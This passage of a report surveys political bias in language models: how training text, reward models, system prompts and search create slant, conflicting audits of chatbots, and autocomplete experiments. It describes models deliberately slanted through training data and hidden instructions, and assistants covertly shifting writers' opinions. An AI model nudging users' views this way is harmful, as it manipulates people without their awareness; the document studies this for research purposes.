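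At the highest dose of added text, the largest base model preferred the company the text favoured in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without it. After post-training, which contained none of this text, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. In the smallest model it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, although even the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, was tiny by commercial standards.

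The slant in Waight and colleagues' experiment survived post-training better than the slant in Graf and colleagues'. Dose and timing may explain the difference, since Waight and colleagues trained their model on thousands of state articles in a row just before post-training, while Graf and colleagues spread a very small amount of slanted text throughout pre-training. Preferences between companies may also be easier to overwrite than a view of a government, which bears on many subjects. The political lean of ordinary web text differs from both cases because it is present across the whole corpus. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection that Ceron and colleagues labelled.

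### Political tuning in one language

Post-training can also create a political lean directly. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tuned two small open-weight models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, towards the left or the right. They built 20,000 training examples from 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements in English-language party manifestos, using each statement twice with the answer options in a different order. The preferred answers for the left-wing version agreed with left-leaning statements and disagreed with right-leaning ones, and these preferences were reversed for the right-wing version.

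The method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. On most issues the models moved in the intended direction, and they moved further to the right than to the left because they started out leaning left. Although all the examples were in English, answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian moved by almost the same amount. The researchers also asked the models for opinionated summaries, a task closer to drafting than answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the summaries still leaned left after right-wing tuning, but less than before. Tuning can therefore shift a model's multiple-choice answers more than its prose.

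A change in English may carry over easily to the other Western languages tested, because the five share an alphabet and many tokens and English dominates most training data. This may explain why the shift was nearly uniform across them despite the gap between Chinese and English answers. Waight and colleagues similarly found that scripted news in simplified Chinese had its strongest effects outside that script on answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many of its characters. Weeber and colleagues did not test languages outside Western Europe, and say their experiment can't identify how opinions transfer.

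### Reward models and the preference for "true" statements

A political lean can enter a model through its reward model, even though most developers don't set out to give their models a party's views. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

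The researchers suspected that subjective human preferences might be the cause, so they trained new reward models on facts and falsehoods. They used four sets of statements, covering science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and three sizes of the base model Pythia. Before training, they removed the political examples, which made up less than about 2% of any set. In 11 of the 12 combinations of statement set and model size, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

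Style could have caused the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for instance, a reward model could treat the two alike. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the lean for one of the four sets, so style probably doesn't explain the rest. Reward models favoured left-leaning statements on climate and labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxes. Some left-leaning statements about climate may score well because they fit the scientific evidence better. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the statement pairs, and its statements for one side may have been more convincing.

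Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, got different results from seven public reward models, using questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The models' preferences were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, and were a poor match for groups with more extreme political views. Both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The studies differed more in what they measured, because Fulay and colleagues checked which of two partisan statements scored higher, while Elle compared the spread of a model's preferences with the spread of people's answers, including on questions about science and personal relationships. A model with only weak preferences on many questions could resemble a group whose answers are widely spread, even if it gives the left-wing statement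 in a partisan pair a higher score.

A reward model starts out as a language model with its own pre-training, so neither result shows that the preference data alone are responsible. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

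Across ten reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, just below medium. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference was hard to remove. These are values rather than party positions, but a political lean could also pass from a base model to a reward model. For example, the left lean of the "truthful" reward models may come partly from Pythia's pre-training.

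### Company instructions and search results

A chatbot's political bias can come from sources other than its training text. According to Waight and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged in May 2025 that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic. The Associated Press reported that the topic was racial politics in South Africa and that xAI called the chatbot's focus on it "unauthorized". A company can produce a similar effect through the system prompt.

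Laws can also lead companies to intervene. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. A gap that large in both languages suggests a cause beyond the Chinese web text that both developers could collect. Post-training under the Chinese rules could be that cause, but a different mix of pre-training data may also have contributed.

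Search results are another source of slant. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in Politico. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site that imitates local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The Politico article, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), describes the result as "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

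The audit shows that these sites reach voters through chatbots. But a citation doesn't show that an answer adopted the site's slant, and NewsGuard has an interest in the problem because it sells reliability labels for news sources. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that promoted candidates in key House races, while Google's products did not promote them. Such differences probably come from how each product selects pages. Someone who asked both for a briefing on the same race could get drafts with different slants even if the underlying models had the same lean.

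State media can influence a chatbot through training and search. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. The collection is for studying how much of this text is in web training data and whether retrieving it changes a model's answers.

### How much of a lean comes from training data

When a chatbot runs without search and without political instructions, its lean has to come from training. The harder problem is to divide the credit between pre-training and post-training, because the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose a developer could build four versions of a model and score how far left each one leans, with 0 as neutral:

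| | Neutral post-training | Left-leaning post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced corpus | 0 | 10 |
| Left-leaning corpus | 4 | 24 |

In this invented example, balancing the corpus would reduce the finished model's lean from 24 points to 10, a drop of 14. Making post-training neutral instead would reduce it to 4, a drop of 20. The two drops add up to 34, more than the full lean of 24, so no single percentage of the lean can be attributed to the corpus. Real models could well behave like this, since reward models inherit values from the base model and post-training can make a weak lean more consistent.

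None of the experiments above built these four versions or retrained a commercial-size model on politically balanced web text. They do show that pre-training text can shift a model's politics, as can fairly small amounts of post-training data. The gap between base and tuned models in *Only a Little to the Left* suggests that post-training accounts for much of the lean users see, though it may be bringing out a tendency the base model already had.

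Comparing companies can't isolate the effect of training data either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages its model supports and its moderation rules all at once. A company could measure the effects of search and hidden instructions fairly cheaply by asking the same questions with each switched off. Measuring the effect of the training data would require retraining the model on different text, which is far more expensive and which outsiders can't do without the company's data.

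## Audits of the political lean in chatbot answers and drafts

Outsiders can measure a chatbot's political lean by scoring its answers and drafts, without knowing what causes the lean. The results of these audits often conflict. The same company's models can score as strongly left-leaning in one audit and nearly neutral in another.

### Political questionnaires

The earliest audits gave ChatGPT the same tests that place people on a political scale. A typical item, listed in *I Am Not Them* (2024), is "The rich are too highly taxed." The model states whether it agrees, and researchers add up its answers as they would for a person. In January 2023, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", meaning left-wing on economics and permissive on social questions, as Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports. Later questionnaires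 have consistently found a left-leaning preference too, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). When Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, they found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shifting politics of Washington, as they write in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues objected in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that such scores depend on how researchers ask. Chatbots often respond to a contested statement by discussing both sides, so researchers add an instruction to pick one of the options. The chatbot's pick changes with the wording of the instruction and of the statement. A chatbot that has to choose may agree with a tax rise but treat it even-handedly in an essay. Ceron and colleagues used 72 prompts for each statement, which averages out much of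 the effect of wording, but every prompt still asks the model to agree or disagree.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left-to-right score can also leave out a good deal. Their audit also found that models sorting news articles by slant often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

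### Ratings by American readers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and made 180,126 evaluations. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

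*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer to one of the questions, whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The answer, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, included the argument that abolition "promotes fairness" but did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated it as left-leaning. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's company xAI. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were indistinguishable from neutral.

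The most convincing part of the study is that readers from both parties saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, their distance from the models' views could have explained it. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and the answers used words such as "complex" and "careful" more often. But readers can mistake tone for balance, since a text can use those words and still give one side the better arguments.

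### Counting one-sided answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots by looking at which side's arguments each answer contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
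| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Arya's position in the middle of the table is surprising because Gab, the right-wing social network that built it, says it is based on "conservative principles". Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including a wholly right-leaning one on transgender rights, but more of its one-sided answers leaned left than right. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time.

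All of these percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If the test was that length, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and the margin of error on Claude's 43% is about 18 points either way. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models in the middle of the table could be.

Counting arguments is a crude test of balance, because one sentence against a wealth tax is enough for an answer with nine paragraphs in favour to count as including both sides. Balance is not always desirable, either. When the Post asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour.

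### IssueBench and requests for drafts

People who draft with AI ask for a text rather than an opinion, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) bases its audit on real requests. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from chatbot conversations and picked out those that asked for help with writing about politics. Annotators replaced the issue in each request with a blank and removed any wording that took a side or fitted only that issue. They kept the rest, including misspellings, so one template reads "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. The researchers combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, to make about 2.49 million prompts. A neutral prompt might ask for a blog post about AI regulation, and a positive one for a blog post about AI regulation being good.

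The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. A language model sorted the responses into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 responses that people had also labelled, it seldom confused texts in favour with texts against, though it often confused "only" with "mostly". The researchers counted a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses fell into one category.

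OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a clear default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The default was neutral on 69 of them, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Some of those 111 are uncontroversial, because 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies such as white supremacy. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree. The eight models behaved very much alike, except that the Chinese model Qwen differed on two issues in Chinese politics.

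Users can usually override the default stance. When asked for positive texts, GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote them on 167 issues, and when asked for negative texts, it mostly did so on 197. But the more often it wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). Someone who asks for a speech against a policy that the model usually writes about positively is therefore more likely to get one with concessions to the other side. These concessions may improve a speech, but the model adds them more often for some causes than for others.

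To see whether the defaults favour a party, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 issues with polls on iSideWith.com, a website where volunteers record their political views. They scored each group of voters from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour, and scored the models' texts in the same way. The models' scores were closer to those of Democratic voters on 17 of the 20 issues, and differed on average by about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

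On ten issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats on the website were almost evenly split on the death penalty, for example, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. The comparison makes voters look a little more moderate than they are, because people with firm opinions would each score 1 or −1 but could still average 0 as a group. The models' more extreme scores therefore partly reflect how uniform their texts are. That uniformity is still part of the concern when millions of people draft with the same few models.

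### Swedish drafts before the 2026 election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces, speeches and LinkedIn posts. Six models wrote 148,302 texts in Swedish between 30 July and 12 August. A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into IssueBench's six categories.

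Each category from "only in favour" to "only against" has a value from 2 to −2, and a model's position on a proposal is the average value of its texts. For the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. It refused three times, and refusals do not count. Its position was

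$$\frac{2 \times 11 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 25 - 1 \times 17 - 2 \times 20}{74} = \frac{-34}{74} \approx -0.46$$

The other five models averaged 0.83. Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender more generally:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreign nationals at once, even for minor offences | 1.43 | 0.63 |
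| Allow prison sentences for children | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views, and co-author Moa Johansson sees more of those views in its texts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. OpenAI's model differed mainly in being more neutral, with mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

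In the last two rows of the table, the five models other than Grok wrote on average in favour of both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. The wording of the prompts is probably the cause. The study's example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", is already a request for one side, and no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals in their neutral form. The scores therefore mix a model's political lean with its tendency to argue for whatever proposal it is given. That tendency can't explain Grok's difference on gender, because Grok was less favourable than the others to one proposal and more favourable to the other.

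Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the average distance between each model and each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, with distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points out of a possible 4. Grok was equally close to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for the number of comparisons.

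Chalmers summed this up as most models landing near the middle of Swedish politics, but the distances are weak evidence for that. Parties score 1 or 2 for agreeing with a proposal and −1 or −2 for disagreeing, with no 0, while a neutral text scores 0. A neutral text is therefore 2 points from a party with a firm view and 1 point from a party with a mild one, whether the party supports or opposes the proposal. A model that wrote only neutral texts would come out closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, wherever that party stood. The safer conclusion is that none of the six models clearly favoured a party, though this also depends on the automatic labels, which the researchers had not finished checking against human ones when they published.

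### What a chatbot remembers about its user

Bruinsma and colleagues sent every prompt to a model that had no information about the person asking. Real users often have months of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on through its memory feature. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University examined the effect of memory in the last days before the US midterm elections, from 31 October to 3 November 2026, and published preliminary results in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

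The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and had them install a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, such as "Where do the Senate candidates in Ohio stand on corporate corruption?" The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

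The repetition matters because ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice. If two answers without memory differ by 0.8 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by 0.9, only the extra 0.1 is the effect of memory. The researchers found an extra difference of about that size, 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, half of what researchers usually call a small effect.

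Some individual answers moved much further. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the judges rated the answer 0 without memory and −3 with memory. The answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The slant usually came from what an answer emphasised, not from its sources or tone.

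The audit covered questions about an election, not drafts. If memory affects drafts similarly, a Democrat and a Republican who make the same request would get slightly different texts, so a single default lean can't fully describe what a product writes. An assistant that follows its user's politics would also be less likely to pull everyone towards one side and more likely to confirm what each person already thinks.

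### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their own models for political bias, but they define it differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angry liberal to angry conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The angry conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

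Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. The models stayed close to neutral on calm questions and showed moderate bias on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones. The overall score doesn't indicate whether the remaining bias leans left or right.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Because most responses have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. The estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses if they make up 1% of the total, or up to 10% if they make up only 0.1%.

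Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how models handle paired requests from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for help arguing for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for Republican healthcare policy. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

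Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade both itself and competitors' models. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with it on 92% of the pairs in a subsample, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the results.

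This test resembles drafting, since many of the prompts ask for essays or speeches, but it measures whether a model helps both sides equally well when users say which side they are on. A model could get a perfect score and still write left-leaning text for everyone who doesn't state a side. That may be why Grok 4 did so well on this test, while 40% of its successor's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments.

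Both companies have since replaced the models in these results. Anthropic still reported a test of political bias and even-handedness for a newer model in June 2026.

### Why the verdicts clash

Four of the audits covered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they rank the three companies quite differently:

| Source | What it reports | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Slant that American readers saw | Strongest, to the left | Weakest | Second strongest, to the left |
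| The Decoder | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Issues with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 | 77 | 43 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Pairs of requests with even-handed responses | 89% | 97% | 96% |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The tests were only weeks apart, but they used different versions of the model and different languages, and one posed questions while the other asked for drafts. A chatbot may take a side when asked whether the rich should pay more tax, then write a cautious essay on the same subject. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

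An audit's verdict on the same text can depend on the reference point. If a country has two parties, at −6 and 4 on a left-to-right scale, the midpoint between them is −1. Suppose the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, is at 1. An auditor could then call a draft at 0 right-leaning compared with the midpoint, while another could call it left-leaning compared with the median voter, and both would be correct. Readers might disagree with both, since they compare the draft with what they are used to reading.

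*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that how partisan the models looked depended on whom they were compared with. They looked fairly moderate next to American legislators and judges, but when they were compared with 60,000 voters on 46 survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side. The researchers had told the models to pretend to be a US voter, so some of the answers may reflect the models' predictions about voters. The difference between the two comparisons still makes sense, because politicians tend to be further apart than the people they represent, and the same answers look more central within a wider range.

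Whether a text seems partisan also depends on the country. A text against the death penalty takes a side in the United States, where a majority has supported capital punishment for decades, but hardly anyone would call it partisan in Sweden, which abolished the death penalty long ago. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that this kind of difference helps explain why models that leaned towards the Democrats in IssueBench showed no clear party preference in their own study, since Swedish politics is generally to the left of American politics.

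Chatbots can also lean along lines other than left and right. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* cites evidence that models answering in English tended to favour democratic leaders over authoritarian ones. Yet a study by Meta's Oversight Board found chatbots far more likely to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may rate an autocrat poorly but still avoid writing a harsh paragraph about that person. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports that European Parliament speeches by mainstream parties on both the left and the right were translated better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. A speechwriter for a small Green party could therefore be at a disadvantage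 even with a model that leans left.

The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 36% of those answers contained a factual error. Because the 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how many answers were biased or in which direction.

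Audits go out of date quickly. In April 2023 Brookings researchers confirmed that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not about Donald Trump. By early May it would write both poems. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded exact model names and dates because a label such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model a few months later.

### Evidence, expert consensus and bias

Some critics argue that a chatbot's answers can lean left because they are accurate. The Decoder argues that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a chatbot that gave them equal weight would be treating facts as matters of opinion. Reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements leaned left, which offers some support for this view, though that lean may have had other causes.

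Both companies accept a version of the argument. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These exceptions to even-handedness are hard to avoid, since few people want a balanced essay on whether the Holocaust happened, but they give considerable power to whoever decides which views are legitimate and where a consensus exists.

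Hall replies that many political disputes are about values. People can agree about the facts of the death penalty and still disagree about how to weigh the risk of executing an innocent person against what a murderer deserves. The evidence that human activity warms the planet is overwhelming, but it doesn't settle whether Sweden should raise its petrol tax, one of the proposals in the Swedish study. That depends on the factual question of how much the tax would cut emissions and on a value judgment about how to weigh those cuts against the cost to people who need to drive. A draft can accurately treat the science as settled, but it takes a side if it treats the tax as settled too.

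This reply fits most of the findings above better than the accuracy argument does. Expert consensus can't explain why a model consistently writes in favour of gender-inclusive language, or why it argues against the death penalty on grounds of fairness. Röttger and colleagues suggest that some of these stances may come from developers training models to encourage fairness and kindness. Models may favour same-sex marriage in their answers because of that training, and not because Democrats support it. The lean would then be unintended, but a conservative who asked for a neutral draft would still get a slanted one.

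Researchers could test the accuracy argument by choosing some questions on which the evidence is awkward for the left and others on which it is awkward for the right. Many economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rented housing, so a chatbot that followed expert opinion should write sceptically about it. If its drafts leaned left even on questions where the evidence is awkward for the left, accuracy could not fully explain the lean. Hall and his co-authors plan to study topics on which the facts are clear. Hall expects that readers may see bias even in a chatbot that sticks to the facts.

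## Experiments with biased autocomplete

Audits do not show whether writing with a politically biased model changes what people write or think. The best-known randomised experiments on this question gave people deliberately biased inline suggestions.

### Effects on tone, topic and style

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) reported in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* that people wrote more positive restaurant reviews when the software suggested positively skewed phrases. In a doctoral thesis, Arnold (2020) found that single-word suggestions made people less likely to caption images with words the software would not have predicted, and that phrase suggestions made their captions even more predictable. Arnold concluded that bias in training data could lead to bias in what people write.

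A suggestion can also give people a topic to write about even when they reject its opinion. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) describes reviewers who rejected a suggestion's claim about a film's writing but still commented on the topic, saying that "the writing of the film was weird". A count of accepted suggestions would miss this influence.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied cultural style in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, including one about a favourite food and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants had autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, and described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The researchers relied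 on the model's existing Western slant, so this is evidence that a model's default slant can enter people's text. They did not test whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinions.

### An assistant with an opinion on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both the text and the writer's opinion. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers chose this question because it is politically relevant, but people are less likely to have entrenched views on it than on most controversies.

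One experiment randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media is good for society, and 491 to write with one that argued it is bad. The assistant ran on GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT. When a writer paused for 750 milliseconds, the editor requested a continuation, which began to appear in grey about 1.5 seconds after the pause. It appeared letter by letter and was at least two sentences long. The writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

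Participants did not see the instructions that made the assistant one-sided. Before sending a participant's text to the model, the software put the discussion question above it, followed by an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials, when someone argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions supported the writer's view instead. So the researchers had the software insert a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one sentence "explaining why social media is good" (or bad).

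With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side, and another 8% were balanced. When the assistant completed a sentence the participant had started, only 62% of its suggestions took the intended side.

### Changes in the posts and in opinions

A separate group of 500 people labelled the 9,223 sentences in the posts. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. The favourable assistant raised the odds of a favourable sentence by a factor of 2.04, and the critical assistant raised the odds of a critical one by a factor of 2.0. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so doubling them does not double the percentage. For the favourable assistant, the share of favourable sentences would rise from 28% to about 44%:

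$$\frac{0.28}{0.72} \times 2.04 \approx 0.79 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.79}{1 + 0.79} \approx 0.44$$

Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence −1 if it was critical, 1 if it was favourable and 0 otherwise. The average post moved 0.29 points towards the assistant's side, an effect size of *d* = 0.5.

Laziness could explain some of this effect, since paid participants have a reason to accept whatever finishes the task. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole; the rest mixed their own words with the assistant's. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while for one in ten the assistant wrote more than three-quarters of the post. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. Convenience seems to explain part of the effect,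 but this comparison is confounded because accepting suggestions saves time, which puts heavy users of the assistant in the fast group.

After writing, participants answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.10 to 0.34, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be about 50% smaller or larger than estimated. The effect on survey answers was less than half the size of the effect on the posts. The assistants evidently changed what many people wrote without changing their survey answers.

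The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with either of the other groups mixes the effect of getting suggestions with the effect of their opinion. Comparing the two groups that had an assistant avoids this problem, because they differed only in the side the assistant took. The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, and the gap in opinion between these groups was about 0.4 standard deviations.

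### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues call this influence latent persuasion. Ordinary persuasion is deliberate, but a model that produces one view more often than another can influence writers even if nobody intended it to, and the direction of the influence may vary with the product and the user. The idea extends research on nudges, which change behaviour by making one choice easier than another. A canteen can nudge customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level, and a biased assistant makes one opinion easier to express. Unlike the customers, who can see where the fruit is, a writer sees only a few suggestions and can't tell what the model would have offered for the other side.

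The influence could also grow over time. Other people read what someone has written with a model, and developers may later train new models on it. If the first model has made one opinion more common in that text, the next model could lean further the same way.

Few participants noticed the bias. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable". Among those who disagreed, 30% said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The question measures awareness poorly, because participants who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer. The answers about influence are clearer. Only 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and about 20% of those who disagreed, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

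### Standardized testing and four political issues

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others were shown suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of AI-generated arguments for testing and then wrote without an assistant.

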